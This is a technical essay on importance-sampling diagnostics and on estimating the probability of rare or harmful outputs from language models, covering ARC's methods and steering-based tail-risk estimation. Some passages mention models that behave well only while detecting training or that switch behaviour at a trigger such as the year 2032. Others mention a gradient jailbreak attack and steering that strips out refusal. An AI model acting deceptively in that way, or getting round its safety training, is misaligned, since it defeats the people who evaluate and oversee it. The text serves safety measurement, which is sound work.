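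Suppose every token is a choice between two options, and the ideal proposal picks each with probability 0.5. A proposal that picks them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 has a χ² of about 0.01 per token, and one that picks them with probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 has a χ² of about 0.05.

| χ² per token | 1 + χ² over 200 tokens | e^KL over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 17,300 | 130 |
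| 0.10 | 190 million | 13,800 |

The KL count is the square root of the chi-square count in every row. The relation is exact for equal two-way choices, and approximately true whenever many small independent mismatches make log w nearly normal. By the KL count, a million samples are enough for a total KL divergence of up to about 13.8, which is 0.07 per token for 200 tokens but only 0.007 per token for 2,000.

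In a real language model, each token depends on all the earlier ones. The KL divergence still adds up exactly, by the chain rule:

KL(p(·|A) ‖ q) = Σ over tokens of the average KL divergence at that token

where the average is over beginnings of texts drawn from the ideal proposal. The chi-square divergence has no such formula. If χ² at every token is at most c whatever came before, then 1 + χ² for L tokens is at most (1 + c)^L, and if it is always at least c, the total is at least that large. An average of c gives no such limit, because the tokens' factors multiply within each text before the average is taken.

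For instance, suppose the first token leads to one of two kinds of text, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under both the proposal and the ideal distribution. In the common kind the two distributions then match exactly, and in the other kind χ² is 0.1 at each of the next 200 tokens. The average χ² is 0.01 per token, so 1 + χ² for the whole text would be 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, if the tokens were independent. It is actually 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 19 million. A run of a few thousand samples would usually still be fairly accurate, because the poorly covered texts make up only a tenth of the event's probability.

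Dependence between steps can also keep the required sample size small for long sequences. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths across an n × n grid that move only up or right. The target makes all such paths equally likely. The proposal picks each direction with probability ½ until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the rest is forced. The weight depends only on when the path reaches an edge, and under the target that nearly always happens within a few steps of the end. The required sample size is about √(πn)/4, so paths of 20,000 steps need only about 44 samples. In another of their examples, a chain of magnetic spins that each interact with their neighbours, KL grows in proportion to the length. Whether the required sample size grows exponentially with length thus depends on whether the mismatch recurs at every step.

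For a language model, the analyst can partly control how much mismatch accumulates. The ideal proposal departs from the target only where the next token can change g, the probability that the event will eventually occur. If the event is that the text contains a certain phrase, g reaches 1 as soon as the phrase appears, and the ideal proposal is the target from then on. A proposal that returns to the target at that point adds no further mismatch. With a χ² of 0.05 per token for only the first 20 tokens, 1 + χ² is 2.7, compared with 17,300 if the mismatch continues for 200 tokens. If the event depends on a judgment of the complete text, g can keep changing until the last token, and the proposal has to track those changes throughout.

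## Detecting mismatch from the samples drawn (1992 to 2026)

The divergences between the ideal proposal and the actual one determine how many samples are enough, but computing them requires μ. An analyst has only a list of samples, their weights, and a record of which ones were hits. Since 1992, statisticians have proposed several warning signs that can be computed from this list. All of them respond to uneven weights among the samples drawn, so they are much better at detecting a proposal that has overshot the event than one that misses part of it.

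### Effective sample size

*Effective sample size* (ESS) goes back to a 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong. Its purpose is to state how many samples from the target would be as accurate as the N weighted samples from the proposal:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For N samples, equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of N, and one weight much larger than all the others combined gives an ESS close to 1. Many particle filters resample when the ESS falls below N/2.

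Kong worked with the estimate that particle filters use, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Let f be the function whose average F the analyst wants. For large N,

variance ≈ (1/N) Σ p(x) · w(x) · [f(x) − F]²

If the weights are unrelated to [f(x) − F]², the sum is the product of the average weight under the target, which equals 1 + χ²(p ‖ q), and the variance of f under the target. The N weighted samples then estimate F as precisely as N/(1 + χ²(p ‖ q)) samples from the target, and the ESS formula estimates this number from the weights.

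Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed the formula's derivation and concluded that it involves too many approximations for the formula to be a reasonable stand-in for the quantity Kong had defined. They could find the last step only in a blog post that Robert had written in 2010. Because the formula always gives a value between 1 and N, it can't show that the variance is infinite or that the proposal does better than sampling from the target. It also ignores f and the positions of the samples, so a particle filter that ends up with N equally weighted copies of a single particle has an ESS of N.

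Elvira and colleagues used the target as its own proposal for a rare event. Every weight is then 1 and the ESS is N, but the relative error of the estimated tail probability grows without limit as the threshold rises. When 1,000 samples are drawn from a standard normal distribution to estimate the probability of exceeding 4, the ESS is 1,000 and 97% of such runs contain no sample above 4.

### Full-batch and in-event ESS

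The opposite error, a low ESS for an accurate estimate, is just as common with rare events, because a good proposal gives its smallest weights to the outcomes where f differs most from its average. The normal proposal with mean 4 needs only 451 samples to estimate the probability above 4 to within 10%. Its samples below 4 contribute nothing to the estimate but have the largest weights, and *full-batch* ESS, computed over all samples, includes them. As a fraction of N, this ESS tends to e^(−16), about one ten-millionth. In a run of 1,000 samples, the ESS is typically about five.

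This low value does correctly describe the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights. With this proposal, that estimate has a relative variance of about 8.9 million, or 280 times that of naive Monte Carlo. An analyst who can compute p(x) exactly, as with a language model's output, can avoid the problem by dividing by N instead.

*In-event* ESS applies the same formula to the hits only:

in-event ESS = (Σ wᵢ over the hits)² / Σ wᵢ² over the hits ≈ N/(V + 1)

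As a fraction of the number of hits, the in-event ESS tends to 1/[1 + χ²(p(·|A) ‖ q(·|A))], which depends only on how closely the proposal matches the target within the event. For the normal proposal with mean 4, this fraction is about 36%, so 1,000 samples contain about 500 hits and have an in-event ESS of about 180. Elvira and colleagues suggested multiplying each weight by |f| before applying the ESS formula, which gives the same number when f is the indicator of an event. Yang and colleagues use the full-batch ESS as a training signal while hits are scarce, then switch to the in-event ESS.

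Physicists have met the same problem outside rare-event estimation. Iso and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale*, compared two samplers for a field on a grid of points. The two had similar full-batch ESS, but one had the wrong mass parameter, and its value for the susceptibility, a long-distance property of the field, was off by 32%. The other had errors only at short distances, and its susceptibility was unbiased. In a harder model, trained samplers had ESS below a thousandth of N on the largest grid, yet reproduced the average size of the magnetisation to within a few percent. Small errors at many points had added up in the weights with little effect on the magnetisation.

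Elvira and Martino's review summarizes the usual advice that a low ESS is a symptom of malfunction, but a high one does not prove that the method is working. For a rare event, even a low full-batch ESS is little evidence of malfunction.

### The estimated variance and the largest weight

The most familiar warning sign is the standard error computed from the samples. A little algebra shows that it contains the same information as the in-event ESS:

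(estimated relative error)² = 1/(in-event ESS) − 1/N

The largest weight's share of the total over the hits, Q, is closely related. The sum of the squared shares lies between Q² and Q, so the in-event ESS lies between 1/Q and 1/Q². Computing all three numbers therefore amounts to a single check.

Chatterjee and Diaconis make the strongest theoretical case against trusting the estimated variance. They prove that for any tolerance ε there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size works for every target, every proposal and every f with root mean square at most 1. Since the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, stopping when the estimated variance falls below ε can't be a valid test of whether the sample is large enough.

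The theorem is of limited practical use. For ε = 0.1, the upper limit on the fixed sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³. The tolerance is also absolute, so it means little for an event with a probability of one in a million, and Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof for versions that divide by the estimate.

Their example shows why that distinction matters. The target is 100 tosses of the 70% coin, the proposal is a fair coin, and f = 1, so the correct answer is 1. A run of 100 samples typically gives an estimate of about 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.05. That standard error is small in absolute terms but more than half of the estimate, and a single sample holds about half of the total weight.

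Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend the largest share, Q, as a replacement. They average Q over repeated runs of the same size and accept that size once the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. By the inequality above, a share of 0.01 means an ESS of at least 100 and an estimated relative error of at most 10%. They argue that when N is far below e^L, most of the target's probability lies on outcomes with weights larger than any in the sample. Each higher range of weights then adds more to the total than the range below it, so the largest weight seen is comparable to the sum. For Knuth's grid paths, the average share was above 0.2 at 1,000 samples, started to become small at around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

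They also give an example where the rule fails. The proposal picks uniformly among a million points. The target gives just over half of its probability to the last point and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so every point except the last has weight 1/2. In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 samples, the last point is never drawn and all the weights are equal. The largest share is then 0.001 and the ESS is 1,000, both the best possible, although the samples have missed the point with over half of the target's probability.

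### The Pareto tail index

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) examines how the large weights are distributed instead of their share of the total. If the proportion of weights above a level t shrinks like t^(−1/k), then k is the tail index, and the weights have finite variance only if k is below 1/2. In the coin-tossing example with infinite variance, where a loaded coin follows 20 forced tails, each further toss doubles the weight and makes it a quarter as likely, so k is exactly 1/2.

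To estimate k, Vehtari and colleagues take the largest weights, a fifth of the sample or 3√N, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 samples, that is the top 95. They fit these weights with a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, and pull the resulting estimate of k slightly toward 0.5 to make it less variable in small samples. They then replace the largest weights with values from the fitted distribution, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. Their cut-offs come from theory and simulations.

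| Estimated tail index | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Ordinary importance sampling is very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but the error grows markedly as k approaches 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but the smoothed estimate is still usable |
| Above 0.7 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and error estimates are unreliable |
| 1 or more | The mean of the weights is infinite too |

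*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses 0.5 and 0.7 as the important levels.

Weights of the form p/q have a mean of at most 1 under the proposal, so the true k can't exceed 1. An estimate above 1, as in the last row, means that the sample is too small to have reached the part of the tail where large weights become rare enough to give a finite mean. For example, if p and q are normal distributions with equal variances, the weights have a finite variance however far apart the means are, yet a sample of 1,000 often gives an estimate above 1.

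The tail index can also be computed over all samples or over the hits alone. Over all samples, the normal proposal with mean 4 has an estimated tail index above 1, because of the weights of samples below the threshold. Vehtari and colleagues advise also computing an index specific to f, and when f can be zero they multiply each weight by √(1 + f²). When f is the indicator of an event, this multiplies the hits' weights by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged, so the non-hits still dominate the tail. For a rare event, it is better to fit the tail to the hits alone.

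### Two failures side by side

The diagnostics perform differently on the two Gaussian failures, a shift of 8 for the event above 4 and a shift of 4 for the event beyond ±4. The table gives typical values for runs of 1,000 samples, with the well-chosen shift for comparison.

| | Above 4, shift 4 | Above 4, shift 8 | Beyond ±4, shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate as a share of μ | 100% | Below 10% | 50% |
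| Hits | About 500 | 1,000 | About 500 |
| Full-batch ESS | About 5 | 1 to 3 | About 5 |
| In-event ESS | About 180 | 1 to 3 | About 180 |
| Largest share among the hits | 1% | Over 50% | 1% |
| Estimated relative error | 7% | 60% to 100% | 7% |
| Tail index of the hits | Negative | Far above 1 | Negative |

With a shift of 8, every diagnostic except the number of hits indicates a problem, because a few samples near the edge of the event carry almost all the weight. But the diagnostics don't show the size or direction of the error. The estimated relative error is at most 100%, yet in more than half of runs μ is over ten times the estimate, and so at least nine standard errors away. An analyst who sees an ESS of 2 should discard the estimate rather than report it with a wide error bar.

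The number of hits is the least informative entry because it measures only event scarcity, and the worst of the three estimates has the most hits. Having few hits is still a reason to doubt an estimate, since the in-event ESS can't exceed the number of hits. If there are no hits, the analyst learns that the hit rate is probably below 3/N, but nothing about μ.

For the event beyond ±4, the in-event ESS is a healthy 36% of the hits, but with unlimited samples it would approach about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The other entries also match those of the well-chosen shift, even though the estimate is half of μ.

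Repeated independent runs show the same pattern. With a shift of 8, the middle half of the estimates spans more than a factor of ten, which is hard to overlook. For the event beyond ±4, the estimates agree to within about 7%, but all are near half of μ.

### Regions that no sample reaches

The first and last columns of the table match for a reason that applies to any diagnostic. Suppose two problems have the same target and proposal, and their events differ only in a region B that one event includes and the other doesn't. Unless a sample lands in B, the two problems produce the same samples, weights and hits. If the proposal reaches B with probability r₁, the chance that any of N samples lands there is at most N · r₁. The probabilities that any test based on the samples passes in the two problems therefore differ by at most N · r₁. For the event beyond ±4 and 1,000 samples, this bound is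 6 × 10⁻¹³.

The average weight over all samples can reveal a missing part of the target, but it is little help when the event is rare. It should be 1 when the analyst knows both p and q exactly, and in the example with a million points it is 1/2 because half the target is missing. A missing part of a rare event has probability at most μ, so it lowers the average by at most μ. With a good proposal, the average over 1,000 samples is usually well below 1 anyway, because the samples seldom reach the parts of the target outside the event.

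Yang and colleagues examined how the same limit affects direct measurements of mismatch. They computed two divergences inside the event from many batches of their small discrete example, in which the proposal undersamples one side of the event. The chi-square divergence came out far too low in most batches because its largest contributions come from outcomes that the proposal almost never produces. The measurement therefore becomes less reliable as undercoverage worsens. In the four-outcome example, if a batch from the very lopsided proposal contains no d, the estimated chi-square divergence is zero, while the true value is 1,583.

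Batch estimates of KL(q(·|A) ‖ p(·|A)), which has the proposal as its first argument, behaved much better and clustered near the true value. This divergence averages over outcomes that the proposal produces often, so a typical batch represents it well. For the same reason, it is a weak guide to coverage, and it is only 0.5 for the very lopsided proposal. Computing it inside the event also requires μ, and an analyst who substitutes the batch's own estimate gets zero from a batch that contains only c. Chatterjee and Diaconis had warned in general terms that a diagnostic is unlikely to work if it relies on an accurate importance-sampling estimate.

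Reweighting can't recover a region that the proposal never samples. Iso and Wang make this point about samplers that miss a whole sector of a physical system.

### Checks from outside the sample

Samples can't show what they miss, so a useful check needs information from another source. A second proposal can provide it if it is likely to fail in a different way. Agreement between the two estimates is not enough. For the event beyond ±4, for example, proposals with means −4 and 4 give the same wrong answer.

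It is more revealing to take the hits from one proposal and compute their weights under the other. The enormous weight of a sample at −4 under the proposal with mean 4 identifies the problem immediately. The same idea gives the true variance. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights under proposals q₁ and q₂, then

Σ p(x)²/q₁(x), over x in A = average of w₁(x) · w₂(x) · I(x) under q₂

as long as q₂ covers the event. In this example w₁ · w₂ equals e^16 for every x, so 1,000 samples from the proposal with mean −4 are enough to find that the other proposal has a V of about 10¹⁵, with an error of only about 3%. The analyst can then mix the two proposals. The check remains blind to any region that neither of them reaches.

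A defensive component supplies samples from the target itself. A sample that lands in a neglected part of the event stands out because its weight is close to the cap of 1/α. However, with α = 0.1 and the event beyond ±4, it takes nearly a million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing such a sample.

The whole procedure can be tested on an event whose probability is known. One way to get such an event is to relax the rare event until naive Monte Carlo can measure its probability. For example, if the rare event is a value beyond ±4, the relaxed event could be a value beyond ±2, which has a probability of 4.6%. Naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples estimates this with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Importance sampling with a proposal centred at 2 almost always gives about 2.3%, because it rarely samples the lower tail. The test works when the relaxed event has the same parts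 as the rare one.

Another way is to choose events whose probability can be found by a different method that takes less computation. Yang and colleagues use the event that a particular token appears somewhere in a language model's output. Ordinary samples from the model give an accurate answer, because the model's next-token probabilities show how likely the token was at each step even when it did not appear. About a million samples were enough to estimate one probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to within 0.74%. Success on such events is evidence that the method of building proposals works, but it does not establish that a new proposal, built for a different event, covers all of that event.

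Even when the true value μ is known, the usual score for error can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. This score is the relative mean squared error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)² over repeated runs. An estimate of 10μ adds 81 to the sum and an estimate of 100μ adds 9,801, but no underestimate can add more than 1. A method that always returned zero would score exactly 1, which beats naive Monte Carlo whenever the expected number of hits is below one. Yang and colleagues found that their estimates for a token with probability about 10⁻¹⁰ were the worst in the set, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet showed the largest improvement over naive Monte Carlo by this score.

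They instead score by *quantile log error*, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)| over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of μ. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

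## Searching for rare inputs to language models (2024 to 2026)

As with an engineering simulator, nobody knows in advance which inputs make a language model produce a rare output, so the proposal has to come from a search. The first systematic study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), compared several estimators on small models. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released it in October 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference the following year.

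In their setting, only the input is random. The target p is a distribution over input texts with a fixed number of tokens. The model always outputs the token with the highest *logit*, the score it gives to each possible next token. The event is that the model outputs a particular token t, so μ is the probability that an input drawn from p leads to t. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead keeps the query fixed and treats the output as random.

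ARC wants such estimates because a model will receive far more inputs in use than in training, and because inputs that are rare in training may become common later. One worry is that a model might behave well only while it detects signs of training. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests building an input distribution broad enough to give nonzero probability to anything the model could receive after release, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

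### Two proposals built from a logit

Both of Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods favour inputs that raise the logit of t, written M(x) here. In *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS), the tokens of the input stay independent, as they are under the target. At position i, the proposal is

qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) · e^(sᵢ(token)/T)

The score sᵢ estimates how much the token raises M on average, using the gradient of M with respect to the input, and T is a temperature. Each qᵢ covers only the model's vocabulary, so the analyst can normalise it exactly. The weight of an input is the product of the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ. The average in the score is over inputs drawn from the proposal, so the scores and the proposal have to be refined together.

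A proposal that draws tokens independently can't represent an event that depends on a combination of them. ARC gives the case of a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose each of these tokens is equally likely to be any of 100 and the event is a match, so μ = 1%. A proposal that always picks one particular token in both positions hits every time, but each hit has weight 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 times too low even though the in-event ESS is perfect. Spreading the probability evenly over all 100 tokens gives back the target distribution. The formula for V shows that no proposal with independent tokens has a lower variance than naive Monte Carlo here.

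*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) removes this restriction by scoring the whole input:

q(x) = p(x) · e^(M(x)/T)/Z

The constant Z, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, is the average of e^(M(x)/T) under the target. Summing over every possible input to compute it is infeasible, so MHIS generates samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each input with a long-run frequency of q(x). Each step changes at most one token:

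1. Pick a random position in the current input x.
2. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient of M predicts will raise the logit. This gives a candidate x′.
3. Run the model on x′ and move there with probability min(1, R). Otherwise stay at x.

R = [q(x′) · φ(x | x′)]/[q(x) · φ(x′ | x)]

Here φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Z cancels in the ratio, so the walk can run without computing it. Wu and Hilton adapted the second step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses gradients to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

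### What the temperature controls

The formula for MHIS is an exponential tilt of the logit, with 1/T in the role of θ. A very high temperature leaves the target almost unchanged. As T falls, the proposal moves toward inputs with high logits. ARC notes that, of all distributions, this form maximises

average score under q − T · KL(q ‖ p)

so T is the price of moving away from the target. As in Yang and colleagues' training method, distance from the target stands in for uneven weights.

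The example of a normal variable exceeding 4 shows how sensitive V can be to the temperature T. Suppose M has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and t wins when M is at least 4σ above its mean. The tilt raises the mean by σ²/T, so T = σ/4 centres the proposal on the threshold and gives V = 4.5. Doubling the temperature raises V to 53, and halving it raises V to about 11,000.

The real event requires t's logit to exceed every other token's, but the proposals do not depend on the other tokens' logits. They therefore seldom sample inputs on which t wins with a modest logit because its rivals' logits are even lower. Within the event, the weight is Z · e^(−M(x)/T). At T = 0.5, two hits whose logits for t differ by 5 have weights that differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At T = 5, the factor is only 2.7.

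At a low temperature, MHIS can have uneven weights, and its walk can also get stuck. In the example of matching tokens, the walk can reach another matching pair only through a mismatched one. If a mismatch lowers the logit by 5, then at T = 0.5 each mismatched input is 22,000 times less likely under q than a matching one, and the walk may stay near one pair for many steps. Estimating μ also requires a value for Z. Averaging e^(M(x)/T) over inputs from the target estimates Z directly, but for a normal logit and an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, this takes about e¹⁸, or 66 million, samples by the KL rule. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies random outputs, combines samples from several biased simulations.

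For each method, model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton tried nine values of T between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one with the lowest loss on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Naive Monte Carlo can measure tokens this common, so an analyst could tune T the same way without knowing any very small probabilities. The chosen temperature may be too high for rarer tokens. If the logit were normal, a shift tuned for a probability of 10⁻⁴ would have a V of about 130 at 10⁻⁹, compared with 6.9 for the best shift. Its samples would still hit the event 1.1% of the time, so an estimate of zero from tens of thousands of samples suggests a worse problem than a badly tuned temperature.

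### The benchmark

The models were transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web text and code. The eight input distributions included strings of hexadecimal digits, Python tokens ending in a colon, random English words, and the phrase "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The token at each position was drawn independently of the others. ITGIS requires this independence, and it makes MHIS much easier to implement, but the tokens in real prompts are not independent.

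For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 random tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They estimated the reference probabilities by naive Monte Carlo with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each run of the model produces one output token, so they could use the same runs for all the tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times, so its reference probability has a relative error of 48%. The error is 15% at 10⁻⁸ and about 5% at 10⁻⁷.

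The estimators could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times per token. With that many samples, naive Monte Carlo returns zero about half the time for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ and almost always for one with probability 10⁻⁹.

### The loss and the fitted correction

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the *Itakura–Saito loss*:

loss = μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability μ, so the same relative error is penalized equally for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and one with probability 10⁻⁵. It is a proper scoring rule, so an analyst who is unsure of μ does best on average by reporting its expected value. (ARC's summary inverts the ratio, and that version lacks this property.) The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 100, it is 94 and 3.6. Relative mean squared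 error instead penalizes overestimates more heavily.

An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate through a fitted function,

μ̂ → a · μ̂ᶜ + b

They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, and tested each token with values fitted to the other tokens. An estimate of zero becomes b, a small positive number. If b is 10⁻⁸, the loss for a zero estimate is 1.4 when the token's true probability is 10⁻⁹ and 6.7 when it is 10⁻⁷.

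Besides repairing zeros, the fit can correct a constant error through a, so a method whose estimates are always a thousand times too low gets the same score as a perfect one. A method with no information can still be fitted with a constant, and if the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the best constant has an average loss of about 2.4. ARC uses the best constant's loss as the score for naive sampling. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method separates rarer tokens from less rare ones after calibration on known answers, which an analyst estimating the probability of a single event doesn't have.

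### Results with and without the fit

On this measure, both importance-sampling methods beat the two that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, and all four beat naive sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. According to ARC, this is because larger models are harder to approximate by a linear function of their input tokens and respond more to combinations of tokens. Performance also varied considerably between input distributions.

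The ranking changed when Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates. They used the same models, input distributions, reference probabilities and tuned temperatures, but replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with one that stays finite at zero. In its nearly symmetric form, it is

loss = (1/√μ) · ∫ |t − μ|/(t + ε)^(3/2) dt, with t running between μ̂ and μ

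where ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹². A tenfold error in either direction costs about 3. The table gives the average loss for the two importance-sampling methods and for quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the better of Wu and Hilton's two extrapolation methods.

| Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 |

ITGIS still scores better than MHIS on the smallest model and worse on the largest, but QLD now scores better than both at every size. Only ITGIS beat QLD in any of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, and it did so twice. Parulekar and Liu attribute the poor scores of ITGIS and MHIS to estimates of exactly zero. These occur when the methods find no input that produces the token, which is common for the rarest tokens. QLD doesn't need to find such an input, and its errors are mostly overestimates.

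The size of the gap depends on ε, which determines the loss for an estimate of zero. At the chosen value, that loss is about 30 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ but about 3,400 for one with probability 10⁻⁵, so zero estimates for the less rare tokens dominate the average. A method that always returned zero would have an average loss of roughly 600 to 700, about the same as ITGIS on the four-layer model.

 

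A larger ε reduces the penalty for estimates of zero, and Parulekar and Liu report that the losses of ITGIS and MHIS then fall steeply. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The two studies are compatible. After calibration, the importance-sampling estimates carried more information about which tokens were rarer, but many of them were unusable without it. Noise in the reference probabilities can't explain the zeros, since every token in the benchmark appeared at least a few times in the reference runs.

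### Cheaper walks and larger models

MHIS is slow because each step needs a forward pass through the model and a backward pass for the gradient. On the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured 132 seconds per token for MHIS and 72 for ITGIS. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to speed up MHIS with *delayed acceptance* in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*. A quick test based on the gradient screens each candidate, and the model runs only on those that pass.

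*Accelerating Metropolis-Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance* (2015) explains that such schemes always accept a candidate less often than the original algorithm, so they save time only if the faster test is a good substitute for the full one. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, on 350 reference probabilities, the screening reduced the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy, and also saved time on the two- and four-layer models. The one-layer saving allows about 20% more samples in the same time, which lowers the standard error by about 9%, a small gain when the typical failure is an estimate of zero.

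Cao and colleagues also mention a multiple-try variant but report no results for it. In a multiple-try walk, each step generates several candidates, selects one according to importance weights, and then accepts or rejects it with a Metropolis–Hastings test (*Accelerating MCMC Algorithms*, 2018). This could help a walk cross gaps between parts of the event, but each step requires more model runs.

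On GPT-2, the estimates from both the original and the screened walk were far from the reference probabilities, and most were too low. Cao and colleagues suggest that, with 2¹⁶ model calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the walk rarely visits the event and the effective sample size is tiny. If so, faster steps alone won't make the estimates accurate.

ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces one particular output is infeasible for any such search, so every importance-sampling estimate would be zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues on similar grounds that methods which examine a model's internals are more promising than those that only observe its behaviour. One of its examples is a model that behaves normally until it detects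 that the year is 2032.

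## Steered language models as proposals (April 2026)

In Wu and Hilton's work, the inputs were random and each input determined the model's output. In ordinary use the output is random too, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell and colleagues, released in April 2026 and presented at ICML) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed query. The target p is the model's distribution over outputs for that query, and the event is that an automated judge rates the output as harmful. The proposal is an altered copy of the model.

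### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first measured how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to requests that contain no jailbreak (wording designed to get around safety training). They used 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. A small language model, the judge, grades each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a grade of 0.75 or more counts as harmful. The table compares a single greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

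| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Up to about 1,000 samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more samples the order reversed. The table required more than 15 million answers, yet a query with a harm probability of 10⁻⁵ would still produce no harmful answer nine times out of ten.

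### Steering strength

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without training. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that a single direction in the space of these numbers largely controls whether a model refuses a request. Researchers find such a direction by comparing the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. Steering moves the activations along that direction by an amount the analyst chooses.

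This distance is the *steering strength*, and it has the same role as the tilt θ in classical importance sampling. At strength 0 the steered model is the target. At strength 1 steering removes all of the refusal component, and Angell and colleagues often use a strength below 1.

The analyst can still compute the weight of any output by running both the steered and unsteered models on it. But no formula gives the effect of a given steering strength on the probabilities of whole outputs. Two equally harmful answers can also have very different weights, unlike under an exponential tilt.

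Angell and colleagues state the support condition as a requirement that KL(p ‖ q) be finite, and they use the other two controls partly to guarantee this. The requirement is stricter than the method needs. A steered model already meets it when it samples from its full distribution, because it gives every token nonzero probability and outputs have a maximum length.

### The trade-off between harm and variance

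In the trade-off Angell and colleagues describe, stronger steering raises the average harm score of the samples, which increases the mismatch between proposal and target and, in turn, the variance. Their experiments, however, depend on the variance first falling as steering gets stronger. Splitting the variance into event scarcity (too few hits) and weight dispersion (uneven weights among the hits) explains this initial fall.

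At steering strength 0 there is no dispersion, and V is 9,999 for a harm probability of 10⁻⁴. As the strength increases, the hit rate r rises and event scarcity falls. The variance goes back up only if steering also changes the relative probabilities of the harmful answers. Overall mismatch with the target does not by itself increase the variance, since the ideal proposal is also far from the target.

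Steering could also distort the harmful answers themselves. Suppose the target opens 80% of its harmful answers to a query with a disclaimer. A strongly steered model might almost always omit the disclaimer, because steering suppresses the model's reluctance. If the weights are equal among answers with a disclaimer and equal among those without one, the two parts of the variance for μ = 10⁻⁴ are as follows.

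| Steering | Hit rate r | Harmful answers with a disclaimer | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 80% | 9,999 | 0 | 9,999 |
| Weak | 1% | 50% | 99 | 36 | 135 |
| Moderate | 20% | 20% | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Strong | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 710 | 710 |

The strong setting still has a far lower variance than naive Monte Carlo, but most runs of 500 samples give a misleading estimate. In 64% of runs, no answer with a disclaimer appears, and the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value. The in-event ESS is about 450 in these runs, so it doesn't reveal the error. If one answer with a disclaimer does appear, the estimate is about twice the true value.

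### Mixing and switching

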